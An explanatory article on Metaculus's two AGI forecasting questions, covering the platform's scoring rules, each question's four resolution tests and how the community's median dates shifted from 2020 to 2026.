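# The Metaculus AGI questions and the history of their community forecasts, 2020 to 2026

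## Metaculus and how to read its AGI dates

Metaculus is an online platform where members of the public forecast events such as elections, epidemics and new technologies. Two of its questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do as wide a range of intellectual work as a person can. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), posted by the user Anthony on 18 January 2020, asks when a single "weakly general" system will be able to pass four tests that an educated person would find manageable. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020 with harder tests, including a robotics task and a two-hour conversation in which expert judges try to identify the machine. The dates reported for these two questions are among the most quoted AGI forecasts. Both are now more than twenty years earlier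 than in 2020, although both moved later for a time in 2025.

### The platform

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, both then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, founded Metaculus in 2015 with Max Wainwright, a former postdoctoral researcher. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of disruptive technologies such as AI. AI has long been one of Metaculus's main subjects. The site had about 1,300 registered users when Science News described it in *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* (2016). By 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast on the general AI question alone.

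On a yes-or-no question, the simplest kind, a user reads the background, perhaps argues with others in the comments, and moves a slider to a probability. In 2016 Metaculus users gave a 32% chance that the United Kingdom would vote to leave the European Union, which it did. Aguirre told Science News that the point was to get the probability rather than a yes or a no. Things with a 32% chance happen about a third of the time, so a single surprise cannot show that the figure was wrong, but a long run of forecasts can show whether the probabilities are accurate. In a review of more than 2,000 early predictions on the site, events to which users had given 80% happened about eight times in ten.

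Metaculus is a forecasting platform, though journalists often call it a prediction market. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Metaculus users state their probabilities directly, and the site combines them and later scores each user against the outcome. In a 2023 essay, Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, argued that markets mix up the search for truth with the search for profit, and that large enough stakes tempt traders to manipulate an outcome instead of predicting it. The usual reply is that people think harder with their own money at risk. Dempsey answered that research does not consistently support this, and that forecasting platforms can beat markets. Metaculus pays cash prizes in many of its tournaments, but otherwise users compete for scores, medals and reputation. Because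 users don't trade, nobody has ever lost money on the site's AGI dates, and a user who thinks a date is absurd can do little about it except add another forecast to the pool.

Each Metaculus question has resolution criteria, written conditions that determine when the site's administrators will settle it and with what answer. Users are supposed to forecast when those conditions will be met, whether or not they would call the result AGI. An opinion poll, by contrast, can ask people whether they expect "human-level AI" and let them decide what that is.

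### From many forecasts to one date

On a question about when something will happen, a user forecasts by drawing a probability curve over a range of dates, high over the dates that seem likely and low over the rest. The site's sliders produce a bell-shaped curve, and a user can add up to four more curves and give each a weight. Someone who thinks that AGI will come either within five years or not until the middle of the century can draw two peaks. The date range for the general AI question ends in December 2199, but users can also place probability beyond that date, which covers the possibility that AGI never arrives.

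Metaculus combines each user's latest forecast into one curve, called the community prediction. Newer forecasts get more weight, so the prediction can move when recently active users change their minds, even if many others leave their old forecasts in place.

The date that newspapers quote is the median of the combined curve: the date by which the community prediction gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. In mid to late 2026, Metaculus displayed 8 November 2030 for general AI, followed by two more dates, 26 March 2028 and October 2036. Those mark the points at which the chance reaches 25% and 75%, and the span between them is the interquartile range. Together the three dates cut the future into four stretches, each with a one-in-four chance:

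- before 26 March 2028;
- from then until 8 November 2030, a little over two and a half years;
- from then until October 2036, almost six years;
- any time after October 2036, or never.

The community prediction therefore gave even odds that general AI would arrive inside a window of eight and a half years. With a spread that wide, the "8" in "8 November 2030" has no meaning. The date is just the point where the cumulative probability reaches 50%, and "around the end of 2030" would be just as informative.

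The most likely date is at the peak of the curve, not at the median. In the snapshot, the second stretch had 25% of the probability in about 31 months, or 0.8% a month. The third had the same 25% spread over about 71 months, or 0.35% a month. A month in the second stretch was therefore on average more than twice as likely as a month in the third, so the most likely month was probably well before the median of November 2030.

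The median is earlier than the average would be, because a small probability of very late dates pushes the average later. Around the end of 2024, Metaculus gave a median of 1 January 2032 for general AI, with 2.7% of the probability beyond December 2199. If that 2.7% all sat at the year 2200, the average would be about four and a half years later (0.027 × 168 years) than if it sat at the median. The median would be the same whether the late part of the curve lay in 2040 or in 2200. This is a good reason to use a median, since some of that late part stands for "never", which cannot sensibly be averaged with dates.

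### What a user earns for a good forecast

All this assumes that users report what they believe. Metaculus tries to ensure that they do through its scoring rule, the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into points.

Metaculus scores a yes-or-no forecast by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the user gave to the outcome that occurred, so a confident mistake scores very badly. If the score were the probability itself, users could do better by exaggerating. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will come up six. The honest forecast is 1 in 6, or about 17%, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calculates that it would earn 0.72 on average under this simpler rule. A forecast of 5% would earn 0.80. With the logarithm, the honest forecast averages −0.45, against −0.54 for a forecast of 5% and −0.50 for one of 30%. More generally, if a user believes the chance is *q* and states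 *p*, their expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call such a rule proper. For a date question, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the height of the user's curve at the date on which the event occurred, so users do best, on average, by drawing the curve they believe in.

But users receive points only when a question resolves, and the two AGI questions are scheduled to close on 24 December 2199 (general AI) and 1 January 2200 (weakly general AI). These distant dates matter because Metaculus averages each user's score over the whole period from opening to scheduled close, even if the question resolves early, and counts the time after resolution as zero.

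The zeros remove an incentive to forecast too high early on. For example, a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only as a yes, since a no has to wait for the deadline. If the site averaged scores only up to the resolution, users could raise their scores by forecasting close to 100% at the start and coming down later, whatever they believed.

Even a perfect forecast earns few points on a question scheduled to run for 179 years if the question resolves early. If general AI arrives on 8 November 2030, the question will have been live for a little over ten years, under 6% of its scheduled life. The best score Metaculus allows on a date question, measured against a flat curve that treats all dates alike, is +183, but this is scaled by the share of the scheduled life that a forecast covers. A user who had held the perfect forecast since the first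 day would therefore finish with about 10 points, and one who adopted it at the end of 2026 would get about 4. Both scores are below +14, the median that users had earned on resolved questions about dates and numbers as of November 2023.

Forecasters may also never receive any points, because the administrators can close a question without an answer if its criteria turn out to be unclear. They did this with a question on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, because its text did not define "ignition" and researchers use the word in different ways. Metaculus acknowledges that clear questions are harder to write about the more distant future.

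None of this rewards anyone for lying about AGI, but it also doesn't reward the effort of reading the criteria closely, thinking about the tail of the curve and coming back to revise. The AGI dates are therefore more likely to suffer from carelessness than from dishonesty, and how much they do depends on motives outside the scoring rule, such as curiosity and the respect of other forecasters. Organisers of other long-range forecasts have tried to reward forecasters without waiting for questions to resolve. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* explains that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a four-month exercise with 169 forecasters, used "reciprocal scoring" for its distant questions. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, which the organisers can check at once, but it ties the reward to agreement with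 other people and only indirectly to the truth.

### The dates so far

The table gives the median forecasts for both questions at five points in time, with the interquartile range in brackets where one is available. The early 2020 figure for weakly general AI is from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the 2022 figures are from Hadshar. The figures from the end of 2024 onward are those Metaculus displayed.

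| When read | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 (early in the year) | around 2070 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 11 December 2026 (10 September 2025 to 5 October 2029) | 1 January 2032 (26 July 2027 to 9 April 2043) |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (13 October 2028 to June 2045) |
| Latest | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029), read in mid to late 2026 | 15 April 2030, read on 6 December 2026 |

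By far the largest fall came between the first two rows, and it was over before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Between then and the end of 2024, the general AI median moved about eight years earlier, and the weakly general AI median one or two. Since then, the medians have moved both earlier and later, by little more than three years at most. The five rows miss some of these movements. In early 2025, between the third and fourth rows, the general AI median was 4 April 2030. Around spring 2026, between the fourth and fifth, Metaculus still had it at February 2033.

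The Metaculus medians recorded in early 2025 and December 2026 are only eleven days apart, but forecasters' views changed over those nearly two years. In early 2025, the community prediction gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive before 10 October 2026 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by April 2030. The first date has passed, and the question is still open. Ruling out the period before that date leaves 75 percentage points of the original probability, of which 25 fall between October 2026 and April 2030. The early 2025 forecast, updated only for the passage of time, therefore implies a one-in-three chance of general AI by April 2030, whereas the December 2026 forecast gives a one-in-two chance.

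The calculation also works in the other direction. If users had learned nothing since early 2025 except that no such system had appeared by October 2026, their median should have moved later, to the date at which the old curve reached 62.5%, which is between April 2030 and April 2038. A median that slips by a year or two may therefore mean that forecasters have become more doubtful about AI, or only that they have kept their old opinion as time passed.

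## The January 2020 question on weakly general AI

Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre posted the weakly general AI question under the username "Anthony". He thought experts disagreed too widely for their forecasts to be of much use. The question's background text cites two surveys, and Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces that text as it stood in March 2023. In one survey, half of the AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect a 50% chance until 2100 or later. In the other, the combined forecast had an interquartile range from 2040 to well past 2100. Aguirre hoped that Metaculus users could narrow these ranges considerably.

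The question's title originally referred to artificial general intelligence, and the web address of the page that Anthony created still contains the words "first artificial general intelligence system". The early text, as forecasters quoted it, defined "an artificial general intelligence". By March 2023 the defined term was "AI system" and the title referred to weakly general AI. The four tests are the same in both versions, so the edit changed the name for a system that passes but not the difficulty of passing. Some forecasters had complained that people took the date for a forecast of human-level AI, which the tests do not measure.

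### Four tests for one system

To settle the question, an AI system must be able to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for conversation programs;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using a paper from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages, and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
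- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all four. It should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to name the objects on the screen while it plays. Aguirre wanted to exclude a bundle of specialised programs behind a shared interface, and noted that he did not mean this as a test of introspection.

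In 2020 that condition was hard to meet, because no program could both write text and play video games. The leading models of 2026 handle text and images and operate computers, so they are unified in the sense Aguirre seems to have had in mind. But they also raise a case he did not foresee, since a model could write its own game-learning program, run it for 99 hours and then describe what it had found. The question's text does not make clear whether the model would then have learned the game or merely added a specialised part.

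The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, or through a confident and credible statement from a system's developers that the system could pass. If people disagree about a system, Aguirre and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The resolution date is then the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the vote comes much later. A vote in 2027 could therefore resolve the question to a date in 2026, and a user who thinks an existing system qualifies should put some probability on dates that have passed.

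### The Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, sponsored by the American businessman Hugh Loebner, made this a regular contest from 1991. Each contest awarded a bronze medal to the most human-like program. The silver was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation, and no program ever won it. After the first contest, Shieber (1994) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the competition had no clear purpose, that its design ruled out any useful result and that the technology was nowhere near ready for it. The contest continued until 2019, when, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing Test*, the organisers switched to a format without judges, and they then discontinued it.

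A system can still meet Aguirre's condition because he asked for a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but somebody would have to decide which modern experiment is close enough to the old contest. Metaculus also had a narrower question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Five forecasters gave a median of July 2031, although the prize no longer existed, and the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

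The obvious candidate is an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published in 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, so the judges did worse than chance.

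But this test was easier than the one for the silver medal. The judges were students and paid online participants, and in the later Loebner contests a judge had about 25 minutes. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing Test*, written in 2023, called the silver medal test the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. The judge tries to make the machine fail and can change tactics during the conversation. One participant in *Is weakly general AI already possible*, an online debate from the GPT-4 period, gave the example of a judge who proposes a board game by text, since GPT-4 played most board games badly.

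That trick probably works less well now that models are much stronger. A skilled judge today would more likely look for answers that are too fast, too knowledgeable or too patient. Passing would then depend on how well a model hides its abilities. A commenter on one betting site pointed out that a system can be very capable and still be poor at playing a human. So GPT-4.5's result makes a pass by a 2026 model likely, but it doesn't show that such a model would *reliably* beat experienced judges with 25 minutes each.

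### Winograd schemas and the SAT

A Winograd schema is a sentence in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the piano. If "wide" is replaced with "narrow", "it" is the door. Grammar alone does not settle this, so people rely on what they know about pianos and doors. The inventors hoped that a machine would need the same everyday knowledge. Early sets were small, and programs could often guess from word associations, so researchers built WinoGrande, about 44,000 problems filtered to make such guessing harder. Aguirre named WinoGrande as an acceptable version.

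Guessing earns 50% on WinoGrande. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 77.7% in 2020 and its GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, both below Aguirre's 90% threshold. Google reported just over 90% for PaLM 2 that year. Developers have since moved to harder benchmarks, and a current model would almost certainly clear the threshold.

The mathematics in the SAT is easier still for today's systems. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on the maths section, above the 600 that Aguirre gave as the 75th percentile. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% in 2026 on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Reading equations from a photographed exam page is routine for such models.

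Aguirre allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, so that a system would have to do mathematics instead of recalling answers. Companies train large models on vast amounts of text from the web, where old SAT papers and their worked solutions are easy to find. A bettor in the comments of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, doubted that anybody would remove them from a training run just to satisfy Metaculus. On a literal reading, a model that can solve research problems may fail the high-school test because its training data included too many SAT exams. A panel could reasonably waive the rule for a system that plainly has no need to memorise, but that would depart from the question's text.

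### Montezuma's Revenge

In the 1984 game Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding traps. AI researchers have used it for years because it gives so little feedback. The explorer has to climb ladders, cross gaps and get past a rolling skull to reach the first key, which earns the first points. A program that starts with random moves and repeats whatever earns points may therefore never score.

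A model can finish the first level without passing Aguirre's test. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that a player can reach level two after visiting 15 of the 24 rooms and collecting three of the four keys. The other nine rooms can remain unseen, and some rooms are dark unless the player has found a torch.

Specialised programs can explore all 24 rooms, though usually not within the time limit. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares its method with Go-Explore, an established algorithm that records the places it has reached and returns to them to explore further. Neither program can answer SAT questions. Over 50 paired runs, Go-Explore found every room in 62% of runs and TopoExplore in 60%. The median successful run took 42 million frames for Go-Explore and 43 million for TopoExplore. An Atari console displays 60 frames a second, so the 100 hours allowed equal 21.6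 million frames. The typical successful run therefore needed almost twice the permitted play, although the quickest runs may have fit within it. If the researchers counted only the frames on which the program chose a move, the playing time was longer.

No general-purpose model is known to have met the condition as written. The most direct published attempt, *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), is now badly out of date because it tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4o was given four frames at a time and a list of the available actions, with no training on the game and no description of its aim. It correctly worked out that it should fetch the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves, and it scored zero.

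Models have since become much better at unfamiliar games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports results on a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions. The testers had recruited about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. Notebookcheck describes a hobbyist's run in which Astra worked through the spatial puzzles of the 3D game Portal. These results are relevant to the half of the task that GPT-4o could already do, working out where to go, and to some extent to the half it could not. But ARC's games wait for the player to move, whereas a jump in Montezuma's Revenge fails if it is a fraction of a second late.

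When the software designer Andy Matuschak considered the question in the GPT-4 period, he was fairly confident that a specially tuned GPT-4 could pass the other three tests, but he thought it was too slow to play the game in real time. Aguirre's wording may make speed less of a problem, because he limited the system to the *equivalent* of 100 hours, which is a limit on how much of the game it plays. An emulator can pause after every frame while the model computes its next move, without adding to the hours of play.

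His wording is less clear about prior knowledge. The SAT test restricts what a system may have seen in training, but the game test has no rule on this except that the system must learn from "just visual inputs". Any large model's training data probably includes walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge and descriptions of its map. A strict judge could say that the model had not learned the game from the screen, though a more lenient judge could point out that people read walkthroughs too.

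### Whether the question should already have resolved

Some argue that weakly general AI already exists and that the question's tests were only ever a proxy for it. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about OpenAI's computer-using agent Operator, takes an extreme version of this view. It argues that GPT-3, for language, and Agent57, a DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games, had together met the spirit of the question by 2020, and that only the Atari condition has kept the question open. Matuschak made a similar judgment about a later model, calling GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it matched or beat a well-educated teenager at most short intellectual tasks.

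Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick, citing a post by Stefan Schubert, credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Mollick had made much the same point in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News.

This is about right as a summary of AI in general, but it does not meet Aguirre's conditions. It credits three different models with passing the tests, while he required a single model to pass them all. GPT-3 was more than twelve points short of the required score on WinoGrande. The news report also describes the SAT result as roughly 75% accuracy, but the condition is to do as well as the 75th percentile of students. A 2026 model would resolve these problems, since it would do better than all three on their respective tests. That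 would still leave the training-data rule, the question of which Turing test counts, and a game that no general-purpose model is known to have explored in full.

Opponents of early resolution have mostly cited Montezuma's Revenge and the rule that a single system must pass all four tests. One Manifold trader gave those two reasons for betting against weak AGI by the end of 2025. Another trader thought that every requirement except the Turing test and unification had already been met, and someone promptly replied that nobody had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree. There is a good argument for keeping the published conditions. Thousands of forecasts rest on them, and if the site waived a condition whenever it began to look silly, users would have to forecast the administrators' decisions as well as the progress of AI. Some forecasters also regard the game as the most informative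 of the four tests, because it is the only one that requires a system to learn over a long stretch of experience.

The Manifold market is a useful comparison because its creator tried the looser approach. He started from the Metaculus question but promised to resolve the market by his own judgment, together with a consensus of industry experts. Traders still asked what would happen if the experts declared weak AGI while the Atari test remained unsolved, or if nobody ever ran the Turing test. Others objected that people who sell AI are bad judges of it. The creator said that he basically expected weak AGI by the deadline but was betting against it because he doubted that experts would recognise it. At one point before the deadline, the market's probability was 29%.

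The question was still open on Metaculus in the second half of 2026, with 682 comments. This means that neither the site's administrators nor a panel of Aguirre and two experts had accepted any system as meeting the conditions. That is the correct outcome under the question's wording, though the developer of a leading model could probably change it with one well-supported announcement.

### Why the date is still in the future

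The latest median, 3 September 2027, was about a year away when Metaculus displayed it in mid to late 2026. That forecast is compatible with a belief that AI is very close to passing each of the four tests, because a single system must pass all of them. Suppose a user thinks that, within a year, some system will have a 95% chance of an accepted pass on the Winograd schemas, 80% on the Turing test, 60% on the SAT with its training-data rule, and 50% on the game. If the four are independent, the chance of passing all of them is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50, or about 23%. Because this is below 50%, the user's median is more than a year away, even though the chance of passing each test is at least 50%.

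The percentages for the SAT and the game in this example depend mostly on whether anybody will bother to run the tests, rather than on ability. A participant in *Is weakly general AI already possible* made this point early, saying that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when it would be worth somebody's while to do so. AI companies advertise their models with new and difficult benchmarks, and results on a 1984 video game and a school exam would not impress customers. An outsider with an emulator and enough money for the computing could supply the missing game run, but only the developer knows which SAT papers were in the training data.

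The question resolves to the day of the first public description, however long the panel takes to rule. The median therefore includes the time it takes someone to demonstrate the system and publish the evidence. Forecasters who considered Montezuma's Revenge separately expected AI to be able to learn it soon. In spring 2025, 61 users of Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gave a median of 29 January 2026 for an AI that could learn the game in under 30 minutes. Aguirre's question allows 200 times as much play.

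Many users may not be thinking about the tests at all. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" that could move a forecast and vote on their strength. In October 2025, the top five on Anthony's question included a Chinese attack on Taiwan, with 27 votes, and the admission of an AI to an arts university in Vienna, with 22. The other three were about reliable agents, computing contracts, and power grids and export controls. None of the five mentioned any of the tests. A few dozen votes, some of them evidently jokes, are not enough to establish what 1,700 forecasters had in mind. But a user who thinks about chips and wars is forecasting AI progress in general, and will not necessarily move the date earlier when a model gets better at video games.

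## The August 2020 question on general AI

Matthew Barnett, who later worked at the research group Epoch AI, wrote the general AI question, which opened seven months after Aguirre's. Some forecasters thought Aguirre's tests fell well short of what people usually mean by AGI. One of them said so in a comment on Linch's (2020) essay *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*, adding that nobody knew how many users had read the fine print. Another reader agreed and mentioned helping Barnett with a new question that was still open to suggestions.

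Barnett kept Aguirre's plan of four tests for one system but made the tests harder. Aguirre had picked tasks that a typical college graduate could easily complete. Barnett's only had to be "completable by at least some humans". In the text that Metaculus displayed in February 2026, a single system must be able to:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the participants can send text, images and audio files;
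- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read;
- average at least 90% across all the subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for AI systems;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems, with one attempt at each.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, a play-money copy of the question, sets out the resolution rules in full. They are much the same as Aguirre's, except that Barnett takes his place on the panel of three. Because a credible statement from the developers is enough, a company's system doesn't have to build the model car if the company can persuade people that it could.

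The question's text has changed since it opened in August 2020. It now names the MMLU and APPS benchmarks, whose papers came out in September 2020 and May 2021, so the original text cannot have included either. The current text also specifies a "circa-2021" model car. People who forecast in the first months were answering a somewhat different question.

A later edit made the question's criteria easier to meet by removing the requirement of at least 75% in every MMLU subject, which had applied on top of the 90% average. The Manifold copy still has both conditions, and *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025), a review of AGI forecasts, quoted both in February 2025. The 75% minimum was gone by February 2026 and was still absent from the text on Metaculus that March.

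### The exam and the programming problems

MMLU has about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the exam, GPT-3 scored 44% and ordinary online workers scored about 35%. Hendrycks's team estimated that specialists, each answering in their own field, would average about 90%. Barnett's threshold therefore requires one system to have specialist knowledge in many subjects, so "at least some humans" can only mean different humans for different subjects.

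AI systems have met this requirement. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU in 2024, and the company's o1 passed 90% later that year. Today's models are much stronger, and developers have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores because they are already close to the maximum.

The 75% minimum might have caused more trouble than the average. A system that scored 92.5% in 56 subjects and 60% in the last would average just under 92%, but it would fail under the old text. Virology was a likely source of such failures. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh checked samples of the exam and found problems with 57% of the virology questions they looked at. A system loses marks for correct answers when the answer key is wrong, so one that knew virology perfectly could have scored below 75%. That may be why Metaculus dropped the minimum. If so, the edit corrected for a defect in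 the exam and only slightly reduced the difficulty Barnett had intended.

APPS contains 10,000 problems from programming websites, sorted into introductory, interview and competition levels. Interview-level problems are roughly what a software company might give a job applicant. The question requires "top-1 strict accuracy", which means that the system submits only one program per problem, and the program must pass all of the benchmark's tests for that problem. The best model in the 2021 paper solved fewer than 1% of the interview-level problems.

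Ånestrand found a figure of 22% for GPT-4 but none for newer models, so he estimated one from SWE-bench Verified, a different benchmark in which models fix faults in real software. GPT-4 had scored 22.4% on it and OpenAI's o3 71.7%, and he concluded that o3 would probably solve more than half of APPS. That inference was rough and is now nearly two years old. Coding agents today routinely do work far harder than an interview question, so a leading model would very probably reach 90% if tested.

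The remaining doubt is whether the benchmark grades programs correctly. Some problems have several correct answers, and if the checks accept only one of them, a correct program can fail. If more than a tenth of the interview-level problems have this fault, no system could reach 90% without cheating. Metaculus would then have to accept a corrected version of the benchmark or wait for a developer's statement.

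### The two-hour conversation

In Barnett's adversarial Turing test, the organisers tell the judges to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to try to unmask the machine. One successful demonstration is enough, even though the question uses the word "reliably". Metaculus's administrators decide whether the test was well designed, but the question doesn't specify a pass mark.

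There is no public record of anyone running such a test. Jones and Bergen's GPT-4.5 experiment gave each judge only five minutes, by text alone. In two hours, a judge can return to something the other party said an hour earlier, teach them an invented game and see whether they improve, or ask for a voice message and a photograph of the kitchen. A current model could probably manage any one of these. Keeping up one consistent person through all of them for two hours would be harder, and nobody has good evidence on how often a model would slip.

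Some forecasters have pointed to an easier way to identify the machine. A judge can ask for something that AI companies forbid, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and see whether the reply is a stiff lecture. People refuse such requests too, but they don't sound like a chatbot when they do. A developer could train a model to refuse the way a person would, and the persona that Jones and Bergen gave to GPT-4.5 shows how much a few instructions can help. But a model will probably fail the test unless someone deliberately prepares it to pass.

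Barnett came to prefer a stricter version. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) keeps the two hours and requires all the judges, and all the people the machine competes with, to have expert knowledge of AI and how it fails. This makes the judges about as hard to fool as judges can be. The pass mark is fairly low, however. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the real humans. For example, if each judge faces five people and one machine and names the one they think is the machine, the machine passes when at least half of the judges name a person. Judges who were guessing would pick the machine one time in six, so it can be caught three times as often as that and still pass.

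After posting this question, Barnett, who had also written the general AI question, described the 2020 definition as out of date and the new one as clearer and more thorough. Most of the forecasters stayed with the 2020 question. In October 2025 the newer question had 175 forecasters, a median of 10 May 2029 and an interquartile range from 9 November 2026 to October 2033.

Forecasters were more confident about a similar test with a deadline. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor*, Barnett (2020) asked about a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Three judges interview a computer and three people for two hours each, and Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by 2029. In October 2025 the community prediction was 85%. On the 2022 question, the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 was between 50% and 75%. Part of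 the difference is that the judges in the bet need not be AI experts. Another part may be that Kurzweil and Kapor have money and reputations at stake, which gives them a reason to make sure the test takes place.

### The model Ferrari

The 312 T4 is the Formula One car in which Jody Scheckter won the 1979 world championship. The question links to assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher that sells large model kits in instalments. At 1:8 scale, the finished model is more than half a metre long. To build it, a robot would have to identify small parts from pictures, drive tiny screws and thread flexible hoses, all in the right order over many hours. Aguirre's question does not include a physical task.

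Robots have helped build real cars for decades, but an ordinary factory robot repeats a programmed movement on a part that a fixture holds precisely in place. Barnett's question requires a robot that can read instructions written for people and work out its own movements as it goes. In 2018, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had two industrial arms assemble the frame of an IKEA chair. This took about twenty minutes, over half of it spent on planning. The frame had few parts, most of them large, and the researchers had programmed the order of the steps themselves, so the robot didn't have to interpret the leaflet.

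Newer robots run on models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. These models learn from demonstrations and practice, so they cope much better with slightly misplaced objects. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed such a system making espresso drinks for 13 hours and folding packaging boxes in a factory. Roughly 90% of its attempts at folding boxes succeeded. Robots have since become better at short, repeated jobs like these. But most steps in a model kit come up only once, whereas folding a box takes a few folds that the robot has practised many times. No general AI system has publicly built anything like the model Ferrari.

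Success rates on short jobs are a poor guide to success on long ones, because errors accumulate. Suppose the kit takes 300 operations and any uncorrected mistake ruins the car. A robot that gets each operation right 99% of the time finishes 0.99³⁰⁰ of its cars, or about 5%. At 99.9% it finishes about 74%. A robot that gets 99% of operations right on the first try can reach 99.9% by repairing nine out of ten of its mistakes, for example by picking up a dropped screw. Much of the remaining work is therefore in catching and fixing mistakes, such as noticing that a part is the wrong way round before other parts cover it.

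The wording allows both easier passes and unlucky failures. One reader listed several in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, an essay by Jotto999 (2022). A fairly stupid program might build the car if it had very good hardware, 3D scans of every part and many hand-written rules about how models usually fit together. Or a clever program might know exactly what to do but fail because its hand was too crude. The wording partly addresses both cases. It requires "general robotic capabilities", of which the car is only an example, and it assumes "appropriate actuators", meaning hands and motors fit for the job. But it also says that a single demonstration is sufficient, so a developer who spent a year training a robot on this one kit would have a decent claim to a pass.

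The same reader suspected that nobody would bother, because building model cars has no commercial value. This is a smaller problem than with Aguirre's video game, because the question allows "a sufficiently similar demonstration" and companies will pay well for a robot that can assemble an unfamiliar product from its manual. When such a robot exists, somebody will probably film it, and the administrators will only have to decide whether the product was complicated enough.

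### One system for all four

Barnett kept Aguirre's "unified" rule but adapted it to the new tests. For example, the system should be able to name the parts while it builds the car.

David Johnston, who forecast on the earlier question, wrote in the discussion of Jotto999's essay that the main doubt had been whether anyone would ever put language and game-playing into the same system, since researchers might never find the combination exciting. Language and robotics are a more natural pair, because a robot that understands instructions is more useful than one that doesn't. But developers often build such robots in two layers. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, used one model to reason and plan and another to turn the plan into movements. Barnett's text excludes specialised parts that have been "cobbled together". Two models from the same family, trained to work with each other,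 seem closer to a single system than to a set of such parts, though a committee could read the text differently.

### Which test is holding up the date

In February 2025, Ånestrand thought that AI was furthest from passing the robot and programming tests, and that the robot test would probably take the longest to pass. Programming is no longer much of an obstacle, so the robot and long conversation tests remain.

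The medians of late October 2025 also suggest that the robotic task, assembling a model car, makes the general AI date later. The median was May 2029 for Barnett's 2022 Turing test and June 2033 for general AI, although the 2022 test is stricter than the conversation test in the general AI question. The exam and the programming problems can hardly account for a gap of four years. Most of it must come from the car, from the need for one system to do everything, or from differences between the forecasters. About ten times as many users had forecast on general AI as on the Turing test, and some of them may have been more sceptical about AI.

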